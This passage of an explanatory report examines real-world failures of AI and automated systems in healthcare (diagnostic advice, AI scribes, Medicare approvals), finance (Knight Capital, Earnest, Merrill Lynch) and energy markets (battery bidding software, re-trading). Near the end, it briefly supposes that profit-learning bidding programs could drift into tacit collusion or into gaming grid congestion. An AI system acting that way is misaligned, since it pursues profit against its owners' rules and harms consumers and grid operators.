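The cut in malaria tests was mostly a benefit, since health workers had been ordering far more than the doctors did. The extra anaemia tests were poorly targeted, as one in 27 came back positive, a lower rate than among patients in general. The advice did not significantly reduce the number of cases that health workers missed for any of the three conditions.

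One failure was clearly the user's. The model's advice was to start treatment only after a positive malaria test, but the health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drugs.

Health workers may also account for some of the rest of the disappointing result, because they were only slightly better at choosing which recommendations to follow than if they had picked at random. The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to compare these with the doctor's own plan. By this measure, 53% of the changes would bring the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's and 35% would take it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed were improvements.

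The researchers also tested whether the health workers had given the model too little information. They reran the model with the doctor's description of each patient in place of the health worker's. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's. Missing information therefore explains only a small part of the problem, and the model itself is probably responsible for much of the rest.

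The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, though. The doctors failed to order a test for most patients with anaemia, so a suggestion that differed from theirs was not always bad.

The advice harmed no patients, because the health workers' plans were never carried out. This also limits the study, since health workers may choose more carefully when a patient will actually take the medicine.

The measured benefit depended heavily on how the plans were judged. Three academic doctors reviewed the written records of 59 patients, chosen mainly because the clinic doctors had seen serious potential harm or a large change between the plans. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. For the same patients, the clinic doctors found a drop of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. The two groups disagreed mainly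 about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the clinic doctors may have known that particular patients were unlikely to keep up treatment. A hospital that had relied on the written review, or on its staff's opinions, would have concluded that the tool worked well. Raman and colleagues class this as a failed outcome assumption, meaning that an easily measured substitute did not track what mattered.

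In a larger trial in Kenya, the advice could affect real treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covers 9,691 patients at 16 facilities, where 103 clinical officers worked with or without a language model built into the record software. Clinicians made better decisions and kept better notes with the model, according to ReachMD, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few failures in either group, even a trial this large can miss a modest benefit or harm.

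### AI note-takers

Many doctors now use software, usually called an *AI scribe* or *ambient voice technology*, that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes.

A randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes with ordinary note-taking and found some improvement in measures of burnout. The trial also found that both scribes continued to make clinically significant errors, according to Xi (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*.

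Government staff in Ontario, Canada, tested 20 AI scribes from approved vendors and found at least one problem with each. More than half recorded incorrect medical information, 45% made something up and 30% left something out (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). These are percentages of products, so they do not show how often any one product makes a mistake. The province's procurement minister said the errors arose in testing and not in real appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

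For *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations, many of them staged, through three commercial scribes and catalogued 618 errors, some of which overlap. In one staged consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then decided on a wrist brace. One scribe's note recorded that the clinician had applied the thumb splint, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). That summary would be wrong even if the scribe had transcribed every word of the conversation correctly.

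Errors have also reached real patients. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected several cases, which Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, recounts:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition.
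- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should request a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

The documented harm here is false information in records and letters. Stanciuc does not report any physical injuries to these patients, although a wrong drug name could easily cause one.

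Some errors depend on the setting. Cardiologists in the Netherlands found that their AI scribe transcribed the stomach medicine pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". *Transforming Cardiology with AI* also describes a heart clinic's draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy, after the patient had mentioned their cancer treatment. The first error looks like a context failure if the speech recogniser handles drug names better in English, but nobody appears to have compared the two languages. The second is probably a weakness in how the software summarises, as the draft presented part of the patient's history as the cardiologist's advice.

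Interpreters add another source of error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes staged consultations in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. Two scribes copied 55% and 60% of them into the notes. For mistakes in relaying the patient's words, the figures were 80% and 100%. A scribe that scored well on English consultations could still produce false notes when an interpreter gives it false information. The sample is small, but the test is cheap and a hospital could repeat it with the languages its patients speak.

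There is much less evidence about notes that end up in the wrong place. Britain's medicines and devices regulator received only five reports about scribes in the 12 months to May 2026. They included "file save errors", incorrect information and concerns about consent, according to HSJ (2026). A file save error is an integration failure, but the regulator's summary does not show whether any note went into another patient's file.

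In August 2026 England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) opened an inquiry into scribes in hospitals, as HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported. HSSIB had found that hospitals were adopting the technology quickly while its safety implications were "not fully understood". Most national work on scribes had focused on efficiency, and staff might not have good ways to recognise and report AI-related incidents. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, the inquiry will examine how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm, what risks they pose, and who is accountable for their safety. It focuses on acute hospital care for adults, and HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027.

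Most of these errors also count as user failures if a clinician signed the note without correcting it. But the clinician may be working from memory at the end of a clinic, and nothing on the page shows that something was left out.

### Treatment approval in Medicare

Software can also affect whether a patient gets treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

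Private companies use AI to help review requests for a few services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Providers can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. Under CMS's rules, software can support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies receive a share of Medicare's savings, adjusted for the quality of their work.

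Doctors' groups and members of Congress objected to the plan before it started, arguing that it would delay care and give companies a reason to refuse treatment that patients need. The payment terms are public and confirm that the incentive exists. The allegation that AI causes wrongful refusals needs different evidence.

A delay or a refusal is not enough to establish an AI failure, because CMS intends the pilot to refuse some requests and any approval process takes time, even one run entirely by people. Independent doctors would need to review a random sample of approvals and refusals without seeing the outcomes, then count how many refusals were wrong. Appeals alone would be misleading, since many patients and doctors never appeal. Investigators would then need to know what the software had recommended in each case and whether the clinician had really examined it.

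If wrongful refusals turned out to be common, the cause might be an integration failure rather than the model's medical knowledge. For example, a company could set its software to send borderline requests for refusal, or give its clinicians too little time to disagree. A tester could check by running the same requests through the same software with a neutral setting.

### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

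*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 deployment cases from several fields, including the Epic model, to show how good test scores can coexist with poor results. The cases help identify types of failure, but they don't show how common failure is, because a list compiled to illustrate failures would look much the same whether 1% or 50% of deployments went wrong. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of uses, and collections of cases usually have neither.

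Incident reports have a similar problem. The number that a regulator receives depends on four things:

$$\text{reports} = N \times p \times d \times r$$

Here *N* is the number of uses, *p* is the probability of a failure, *d* is the chance that someone notices it, and *r* is the chance that they report it. Suppose, for illustration, that British doctors used scribes for a million notes in the year that produced five reports. Those five reports would fit a serious error in one note in 100, with one error in 2,000 reported, but they would also fit a serious error in one note in 100,000, with half of the errors reported.

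There is reason to think *r* was low. HSJ searched the regulator's reporting website for the 23 scribe providers registered with the health service and found only three. The regulator added the other 20 after HSJ asked about them. The chance of noticing an error also varies with its type. A patient will probably spot a drug in a note that they have never taken, but may never learn that the note left out a symptom.

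Even studies that check notes systematically can be hard to compare. Some report made-up content in about 1% to 3% of cases, but *Beyond human ears* notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. Evaluations can also cover only a small share of notes. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. The error rate in such a sample will be too high if doctors are more likely to evaluate notes that annoyed them, and could be too low if they skip evaluations on their busiest days, when they also miss more mistakes.

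The Michigan sepsis study could calculate a rate because it included every eligible hospital stay, with or without an alert. The 67% figure comes from one model at one hospital in 2018 and 2019, under one definition of sepsis.

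## What has gone wrong in finance?

Unlike hospitals, banks and trading firms seldom let researchers study their records, so the most detailed accounts of failures in finance come from regulators' orders and legal settlements. These can describe a single failure almost minute by minute, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate because regulators choose which cases to pursue. Many firms also settle without admitting the findings.

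### Knight Capital and the eighth server

One of the costliest failures of automated trading involved no learned model. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million through a program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. The program followed rules that Knight's programmers had written. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, traced the sequence in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013):

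1. The program once had a function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders to fill a large one and counted the shares traded so that it knew when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had formerly switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers, and no colleague checked the work.
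4. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. With the counting step gone, it kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, an internal system had emailed staff 97 times about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when the account exceeded it.

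The cause is unusually clear because the other seven servers had the right code and processed their orders correctly, so this was purely an integration failure. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule on how brokers control their access to the market.

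### Two Sigma's control over its models

Two Sigma is a New York investment manager that trades using computer models. Unlike Knight's program, such models generally learn from past market data. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced settled charges against two of the firm's companies for failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in their investment models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, part of which related to a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules.

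The weakness was in how Two Sigma controlled changes to its models, not in how well the models forecast. Investment firms usually test a model on historical data before letting it trade, but the result applies only to the version they tested. If someone can later change a setting, such as a cap on how much the model may put into one company, without a second person's approval, the firm can end up trading with a version nobody has tested. Restoring the approved settings would fix the problem, so this also counts as an integration failure, even though the system learned from data.

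### Earnest's lending decisions

Earnest, an American student lender, used automated scores to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle with the state (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* details the allegations, which Earnest denies.

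Earnest's system combined fixed rules with models of different kinds. Its model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard for which people chose the variables and weights. A later model for new student loans was meant, at least in part, to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions, which suggests it was trained on them.

Until September 2017 the scorecard used the *cohort default rate*, the average rate at which a particular college's former students default on their loans. An applicant could therefore lose points because other former students had defaulted. The state alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, an example of *disparate impact*, in which a rule that does not mention race still disadvantages one group. It also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. The allegations include no figure for the size of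 the disparity or the number of people affected.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed the problem, because a college's default rate may help predict whether a borrower will repay. If it does, a scorecard that uses the rate would do better on such a test. If a lender tested the later model by how often it agreed with past decisions, the model would score higher for copying an old bias. Finding the disparity requires a separate test that compares results between groups.

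Correct and complete data would not have helped the applicants who lost points, so the scorecard itself counts as a cause. But several of the other alleged failures came from elsewhere:

- Until June 2023, a fixed rule automatically rejected anyone who did not have at least a green card (American permanent residence), before any assessment of whether they could repay. The rule did exactly what Earnest had written it to do.
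- Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model's recommendations, with no written policy on when to do so. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results.
- The law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Earnest's staff chose them from a drop-down menu, which at times left out factors the models used, such as the applicant's type of degree. Staff then picked some other reason. Earnest later had a model generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to find one, and an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the loan without being able to see.

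The drop-down menu is a small but clear integration failure. Even with a perfectly fair lending model, the explanations would have been false if the menu did not contain the real reasons.

Under the settlement, Earnest must run fair lending tests every year and identify events that require extra tests, such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also record each model's data, settings and dates of use, which would make a future failure much easier to trace.

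### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line in June 2025. The bot worked out what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist if needed, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. According to MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable*, it also checked callers' identities and gave them their account balances, and had reportedly cut calls by 2,000 a week. The bot almost certainly used machine learning to understand speech, but it is unclear whether it used a large language model.

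In July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, but it reversed the decision in August. It told Information Age (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*) that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the staff keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment.

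The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that calls had been rising and that the bank had offered overtime and asked team leaders to answer phones. The union was not neutral, since it had taken the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. But the bank also conceded that calls had risen, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which drew on reporting by the Australian Financial Review.

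The bot could still have removed 2,000 calls a week. If staff used to answer 50,000 calls a week and demand then grew by 5,000, they would have 53,000 to answer with the bot's help. The bank would need more people even though the bot was working as claimed.

The 2,000 figure was also weak support for the cuts. Divided among 45 jobs, it is about 44 calls per person per week, or nine per working day. That seems a light load for a full-time call handler, particularly since the bot took over the simplest enquiries. The bank may have had other reasons for cutting 45 jobs, or the reported figure may be incomplete.

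The documented failure is that managers misjudged how much work would remain. This best fits the category of user failure, with the managers as the users. None of these accounts shows that the bot misunderstood customers or gave them wrong balances. The managers could have measured the bot's effect by sending a random share of callers straight to staff and comparing the two groups. To decide on staffing levels, they would also have needed to forecast total demand.

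### An alert threshold at Merrill Lynch

A well-documented case from 2026 concerns software that looks for signs of money laundering and is not a language model. Merrill Lynch, a broker owned by Bank of America, has to report suspicious transactions to the government. It relied on Bank of America's monitoring system, which grouped alerts and gave each group a risk score. Staff investigated groups that scored 20 or more and ignored the rest. If a group never reached 20, its alerts dropped out of the system after 13 months.

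The threshold was a fixed rule, but the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) does not specify whether the scores came from a learned model or written rules. Merrill agreed to a $7.5 million penalty without admitting the findings.

Bank of America and Merrill had tested the threshold properly, regularly sampling groups that scored below 20 and estimating how many would require a report if investigated. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that certain kinds of low-scoring group would often need one. In some instances, the estimated share was higher than for groups above the threshold. The companies nevertheless left the threshold unchanged until December 2023. As a result, Merrill failed to report numerous cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions. After lowering the threshold, the companies reviewed the old groups,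 and Merrill filed many of the missing reports.

This is an integration failure because the threshold is a setting, but the score probably contributed too. A good risk score ranks the groups most likely to need a report highest, so if some groups below 20 were more suspicious than some above it, the score ranked them in the wrong order. Lowering the threshold involves the same trade-off as with the sepsis alerts, whereas a better score could have caught more suspicious groups with the same number of investigators.

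The companies already had the test results and did not act on them for more than three years, so more testing would not have solved Merrill's problem. The SEC had also brought two earlier cases against Merrill, in 2017 and 2023, for failing to file such reports.

The parent bank, Bank of America, had wider problems. In December 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate alert thresholds, as quoted in Vixio's *Latest Payments News*. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against the bank. In the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) issued by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting rules, the bank admitted to violations between 2018 and 2025. The OCC had also criticised the bank's governance, staffing, internal audit and training,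 so the penalties should not be attributed to one badly chosen threshold.

### AI assistants that move money

Banks are preparing for failures by AI agents that make payments. In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned that agents could mishandle payments and said the bank was blocking unauthorised outside agents from customers' accounts (IBTimes UK, *Jamie Dimon Warns Against Using AI to Make Bank Payments*, 2026). In November, The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reported that major American banks were changing their terms to make customers liable for wrong transfers by AI assistants.

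Neither precaution shows how often agents send money to the wrong place. The new terms determine who pays for a mistake but not what caused it. An assistant might misread a clear instruction, a customer might give a vague one, or the bank's payment form might have changed since the developer last tested the assistant. If the customer pays in every case, the bank has less reason to find out the cause.

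Agents' performance can also change after launch, and researchers seldom measure this. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from all fields on evaluating agents. Of these, 83% used technical measures such as accuracy or speed, while only 5% followed performance over time. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper gives higher rates of technical measures for both academic papers (96%) and industry papers (87%) than for the whole set. That is possible only if some papers were neither academic nor industry. But 5% is so low that it's probably still true that few papers follow performance over time.

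### How firms can fail together

Two Sigma's clients and Merrill Lynch each depended on a system that others also depended on, so a single weakness affected several funds in one case and two companies in the other. The same could happen to firms with no corporate connection if they buy the same model, use the same data supplier or receive the same faulty update, even if each firm's own test looks fine.

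Suppose ten banks each use a fraud detector with a 5% chance of missing a new type of scam. The table compares three situations. In the first, the banks use unrelated detectors, so one bank's miss doesn't change the chance of another's. In the second, the detectors share a component that has a 4% chance of missing the scam. If the component misses it, all ten banks do. Otherwise, each bank has a separate chance of about 1% of missing it through some fault of its own. In the third, all ten banks use the same detector.

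| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given bank misses the scam | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of banks that miss it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No bank misses it | 59.9% | 86.5% | 95% |
| Five or more banks miss it | 0.006% | 4.0% | 5% |
| All ten banks miss it | about 1 in 10 trillion | 4.0% | 5% |

Sharing a detector makes it more likely that every bank catches the scam. But when the detector misses it, all ten banks miss it, so a criminal who gets past one bank can use the same trick on the other nine. Customers cannot avoid the problem by switching banks, and the banks cannot warn each other because none of them has noticed it.

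A standard formula shows why a single bank's test cannot reveal the danger. Let *K* be the number of banks that miss the scam, *n* the number of banks, *p* the chance that any one of them misses it, and *ρ* the correlation between the misses of any two banks. The average of *K* is *np*, whatever the correlation. Its variance, which measures how widely *K* spreads around that average, is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

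The variance is 0.475 when errors are independent (*ρ* = 0) and ten times as large, 4.75, when they are fully shared (*ρ* = 1). A bank that tests its own detector can estimate *p* but not *ρ*, however many scams it tries, because *ρ* depends on which scams the other banks miss.

Real firms fall somewhere between these extremes. Firms that buy the same software may still have different failures, because their settings and customers differ. The hospitals that used Epic's updated sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds. Failures can also be shared by firms with different suppliers, since those suppliers may have trained their models on much the same data.

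The observed cases are also much smaller than the failure people worry about most, in which a common AI model disrupts a whole market or many banks at once. Merrill and Bank of America belong to one corporate group, and Two Sigma's funds had one manager. Knight's program moved prices across the market, but it belonged to a single firm. Regulators' warnings about a wider failure are forecasts, based on reasoning like that in the table. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues likewise write that trading agents could react to the same event at the same time and make prices swing more, but they take this from another publication and describe no case of it.

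The forecasts are partly testable. Someone with access to several banks' systems could run the same scams through all of them and record which scams each system missed. If the misses overlapped far more than chance would produce, the banks would be sharing errors, even if they had different suppliers.

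## What has gone wrong in energy?

Electricity grids store little energy, so grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. They forecast demand hours or days ahead from past consumption, the calendar and the weather, then use the forecast to decide which power stations should be ready. Demand depends heavily on the weather in cold places. In Quebec, a one-degree change in Montreal's temperature can shift demand by 100 megawatts (MW), according to LF Energy (2024), an open-source software group.

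In many countries, generators compete in a market to meet that demand. Each offers an amount of electricity at a price, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first. In Australia's markets, the most expensive offer accepted sets the price for every seller. Large batteries buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, usually through software called an *autobidder*. It forecasts prices, plans when to charge and discharge, submits offers and revises them as conditions change. Some autobidders learn from data and others follow fixed formulas. In RenewEconomy's *It’s been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*, energy writer Declan Kelly reports that every large battery in Australia's eastern market uses a bidding platform of some kind.

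### The Kwinana battery

The clearest recorded failure comes from Western Australia, which has a separate grid and market. In 2026 the state's Economic Regulation Authority (ERA) fined Synergy, a state-owned electricity company, A$1.2 million because an error in its trading software had inflated the prices at which it offered energy from its Kwinana battery. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Synergy fined AU$1.2 million over Kwinana battery software error*, the ERA estimated that this added about A$9.5 million to wholesale costs over eight months from late 2023 and earned Synergy about A$850,000. Synergy admitted the breach, and the ERA accepted that it was unintentional.

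The cost to the market was about 11 times Synergy's gain because one offer can set the price for the whole market. Suppose buyers need 2,500 MW and the battery's 100 MW is the last offer the operator accepts. If the software prices that offer at A$300 per megawatt-hour (MWh) when it should be A$100, buyers pay about A$42,000 extra in five minutes. The battery receives less than A$1,700 of that, and the rest goes to other generators. Most households probably did not notice, because individual wholesale price spikes do not feed directly into the regulated tariffs most of them pay, as SolarQuotes' *Are Synergy’s Batteries Gaming WA’s Power Market?* explains.

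Neither Energy-Storage.news nor RenewEconomy's *Big battery owner slapped with hefty fine for pushing up power prices* describes the error or explains why Synergy took so long to notice it. It is also unclear whether any part of the software learned from data. RenewEconomy refers to an "algorithm malfunction", which could mean a badly trained price forecast, a wrong cost figure entered by hand, or a programming mistake.

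This makes the case hard to classify. It was an integration failure if another system supplied a wrong cost figure, but a software fault if the program would have inflated the offers even with the correct figure.

One plausible reason the error lasted so long is that it seldom had an effect. RenewEconomy reports that the offers broke the rules in 83 of Western Australia's five-minute dispatch intervals. That is less than seven hours in eight months, or about one interval in 840. Anyone who checked the battery's average offer, or looked at a few days' trading, could easily have missed it. But if the whole A$9.5 million arose in those intervals, they cost buyers an average of about A$114,000 each.

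The other reason is that nobody can look up the right price for a battery's energy. A gas plant's offer should roughly follow its fuel cost, but a battery's offer depends on its *opportunity cost*, which is a forecast of what the stored energy could earn later. Modo Energy's *The ERA has three problems with how batteries set WEM prices* (2026) gives an example from 12 July 2026, when the market's forecasts for a single interval moved by more than A$300 per MWh during the day, while the final price stayed close to A$110. With forecasts that unstable, a high offer may be a mistake or a reasonable guess that turned out wrong.

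High offers can also be deliberate. The ERA found that another company, Alinta, had broken what appear to be the same rules between October 2023 and June 2024. The ERA's *Alinta Sales Pty Ltd non-compliance with Wholesale Electricity Market Rules* gives no indication that software was to blame, and Alinta disputes the findings. The rules allow companies to seek a profit but prohibit them from including costs in their offers that a company without market power would leave out. Someone who sees only the offers cannot tell whether a program or a person included those costs.

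The same mistake could do more damage now. Modo Energy found that batteries set the Western Australian price in 90.7% of intervals in July 2026, compared with 17.6% in January 2025. In more than half of those July intervals, a battery's bid to buy power for charging set the price.

A battery's owner may justify a high charging offer by pointing to high market prices, even though the offer is keeping those prices high. Modo Energy recalculated the prices for 12 July as if Synergy's batteries had bought the same amount of energy at one flat offer price. In that scenario, the batteries would have charged in cheaper intervals and the peak price would have been lower.

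Synergy also owns power stations that earn more when prices rise. On 71 days when its batteries charged at high prices, Synergy paid A$7.3 million for their energy and earned A$18.4 million from its generation. Modo Energy does not treat this as proof of wrongdoing, because forecast errors and obligations to keep the batteries charged could produce the same pattern. Modo Energy's figures begin in January 2025, after the eight months of the software error, so they are not evidence about that error.

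The ERA has not settled how battery operators should calculate a fair price. In August 2026 it began consulting on changes to its guidance (*Offer Construction Guideline Discussion paper*, 2026). Until it decides, developers have no precise standard for testing whether bidding software follows the rules.

### Bidding software in eastern Australia

Evidence of failures is weaker in Australia's larger eastern market, the National Electricity Market (NEM). On 10 October 2025, the price in New South Wales reached the market's new cap of A$20,300 per MWh for the first time. Later that evening it fell below minus A$600, so generators had to pay to supply electricity. According to Sahand Karimi in Energy-Storage.news' *‘NEM-specific battery optimisers’ capture more revenue during the market volatility* (2025), batteries whose software was designed for several countries' markets missed revenue during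 the spike and risked selling at the negative prices that followed.

Karimi runs OptiGrid, which sells bidding software designed for this market, so he has a commercial reason to criticise its rivals. The article names no battery that lost money and gives no figure for the missed revenue. According to the article, network limits also stopped some batteries from running at full power, which no bidding software could have prevented. If Karimi is right, this was a context failure, because prices moved faster and further than the software was built to handle. Comparing the offers and stored energy of similar batteries that evening would test his claim better.

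The mechanism is believable, because a program can make a bad bid from a good forecast. Suppose a battery has 100 MWh left to sell and can get A$400 per MWh at 5 p.m. The forecast for 6 p.m. gives a 10% chance of the A$20,300 cap and a 90% chance of A$100. Suppose also that these odds are exactly right. The average price at 6 p.m. is then:

$$0.1 \times 20{,}300 + 0.9 \times 100 = 2{,}120$$

A program that plans around the most likely price, A$100, will sell everything at 5 p.m. for A$40,000. Waiting would earn A$212,000 on average. A better forecast would not help, because the fault is in the step that turns the forecast into a bid.

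A short trial could even make the worse program look better. On nine evenings out of ten, waiting earns only A$10,000, and the program that sells early earns A$30,000 more. On the other one, it misses about A$2 million. A tester would need many evenings of data, or simulated spikes, to rank the two programs correctly.

A program can also handle the spike well and then lose money when it ends. All sellers receive the market price, so a program can offer a battery's energy at a very low price to make sure it sells during a spike. If the market price falls to minus A$600 per megawatt-hour before the program withdraws that offer, the owner of a 100 MW battery pays about A$5,000 for every five minutes of discharge. Karimi points out that such events can leave human traders little time to respond.

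Batteries also sometimes fail to deliver what the grid operator has accepted. Modo Energy found that batteries received more notices for this than any other technology in the most recent year it studied, although coal plants had received the most overall. Most of these failures had little financial effect, and they were most common in a plant's first year of operation. That suggests early operating problems, but the notices are not evidence that bidding software was at fault.

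Public debate in Australia has focused on a different risk, *tacit collusion*, in which programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, has raised this concern, and a government-commissioned review recommended that regulators look into it. Kelly thinks collusion is unlikely. He argues that battery owners set their own limits and have different aims, and that an owner can profit by undercutting the others. He adds that software companies have little to gain from building a program that colludes.

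His last point is less reassuring than the others, because a program that learns from its profits could arrive at such a strategy without its developer intending it. The variety among owners is a better safeguard, but it would shrink if many of them used the same vendor's software to make decisions, much as banks that use the same fraud detector can make the same errors. Neither Kelly nor the critics he answers cite a case of collusion between battery programs in this market.

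### Selling the same energy again and again

In Great Britain, storage companies can raise the cost of running the grid through trades that are profitable and legal. Ofgem's *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026), a paper from Britain's energy regulator, explains how this happens. Britain has one national wholesale price, but its power lines cannot always carry all the wind power generated in Scotland to customers further south. A battery on the crowded side of such a bottleneck can go through this cycle:

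1. The battery's operator sells its stored energy for a particular half-hour at the national price.
2. The lines out of the area are full, so the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, tells the battery not to discharge. NESO usually pays a gas plant on the other side of the bottleneck to generate instead.
3. The battery still holds the energy, so its operator sells it again for a later half-hour, or cancels a planned purchase.
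4. If the lines are still full, NESO stops the battery again, and the cycle repeats.

An example with invented prices shows how the battery's operator gains at NESO's expense. The operator sells 25 MWh at £60 per MWh and receives £1,500. NESO then stops the battery from discharging. Operators are often willing to pay for this because they keep energy they can sell again. Here, the operator pays NESO £50 per MWh, or £1,250, so it has made £250 and the battery is still full. NESO pays a gas plant £100 per MWh, or £2,500, for the replacement energy, so its net cost is £1,250. After six rounds, the operator has made £1,500 and NESO has spent a net £7,500.

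NESO estimates that re-trading cost about £99 million in the 2025–26 financial year, up from £64 million the year before. It looked for half-hours in which a storage company had raised its planned output within 12 hours of NESO holding it back, and NESO then had to hold it back again. The estimate will include some changes that the company would have made anyway and miss re-sales more than 12 hours later. It also leaves out any fall in wholesale prices from the extra energy on sale. Ofgem considers the estimate useful as an order of magnitude.

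Ofgem attributes the problem to the design of the market, not to algorithms. The single national price rewards batteries for exporting electricity even where there is already too much nearby. Ofgem says battery companies generally rely on algorithms to set prices and decide when to run, with varying involvement from traders. But about 80% of the cost over the two years came from *pumped storage*, in which a plant pumps water uphill and later releases it through turbines. Their operators plan over days or even weeks, and Ofgem describes the practice as old.

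The swap test supports the same conclusion. A company that replaced its software with a competent human trader would face the same prices and have the same reason to sell again. Changing the rules could remove that reason without any change to the software. Ofgem mentions the possibility of fixing each plant's schedule for longer periods, within the network's limits.

But batteries account for a growing share of the problem. The cost of their re-trading rose from £0.09 million in April 2024 to £3.9 million in March 2026 because companies had built more and larger batteries behind bottlenecks. Batteries with contracts to provide NESO with fast-acting support accounted for 77% of the cost from batteries. Some of the re-trading comes from NESO's own terms, which require these batteries to keep their charge within a certain range and so may force them to export whatever the price.

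Algorithms could still make matters worse. Companies are forbidden to tell NESO that they plan to export when they do not, or to move their exports into a congested period in order to profit when NESO stops them. Ofgem wants companies to have safeguards that prevent their algorithms from moving exports in this way. The concern is reasonable, because a program that learns from its profits might adopt the tactic unless someone had built the rule into it. Ofgem's paper gives no example of a program that did this.

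A developer who tested the battery software on its own would probably see only sensible trades. The cost appears when the test includes the network and NESO's responses, so it belongs in the systemic layer of Weidinger and colleagues' scheme.

### Hydro-Québec's demand forecasts

Hydro-Québec, the power company that runs Quebec's grid, has moved its demand forecasting to neural networks, apparently with good results. Demand in the province rises steeply in cold weather, when people turn up their heating, and rises again in hot weather, when they use air conditioning. Stéphane Dellacherie of Hydro-Québec calls the resulting graph a "banana curve". If Montreal is five degrees colder than forecast, demand could be about 500 MW higher than expected.

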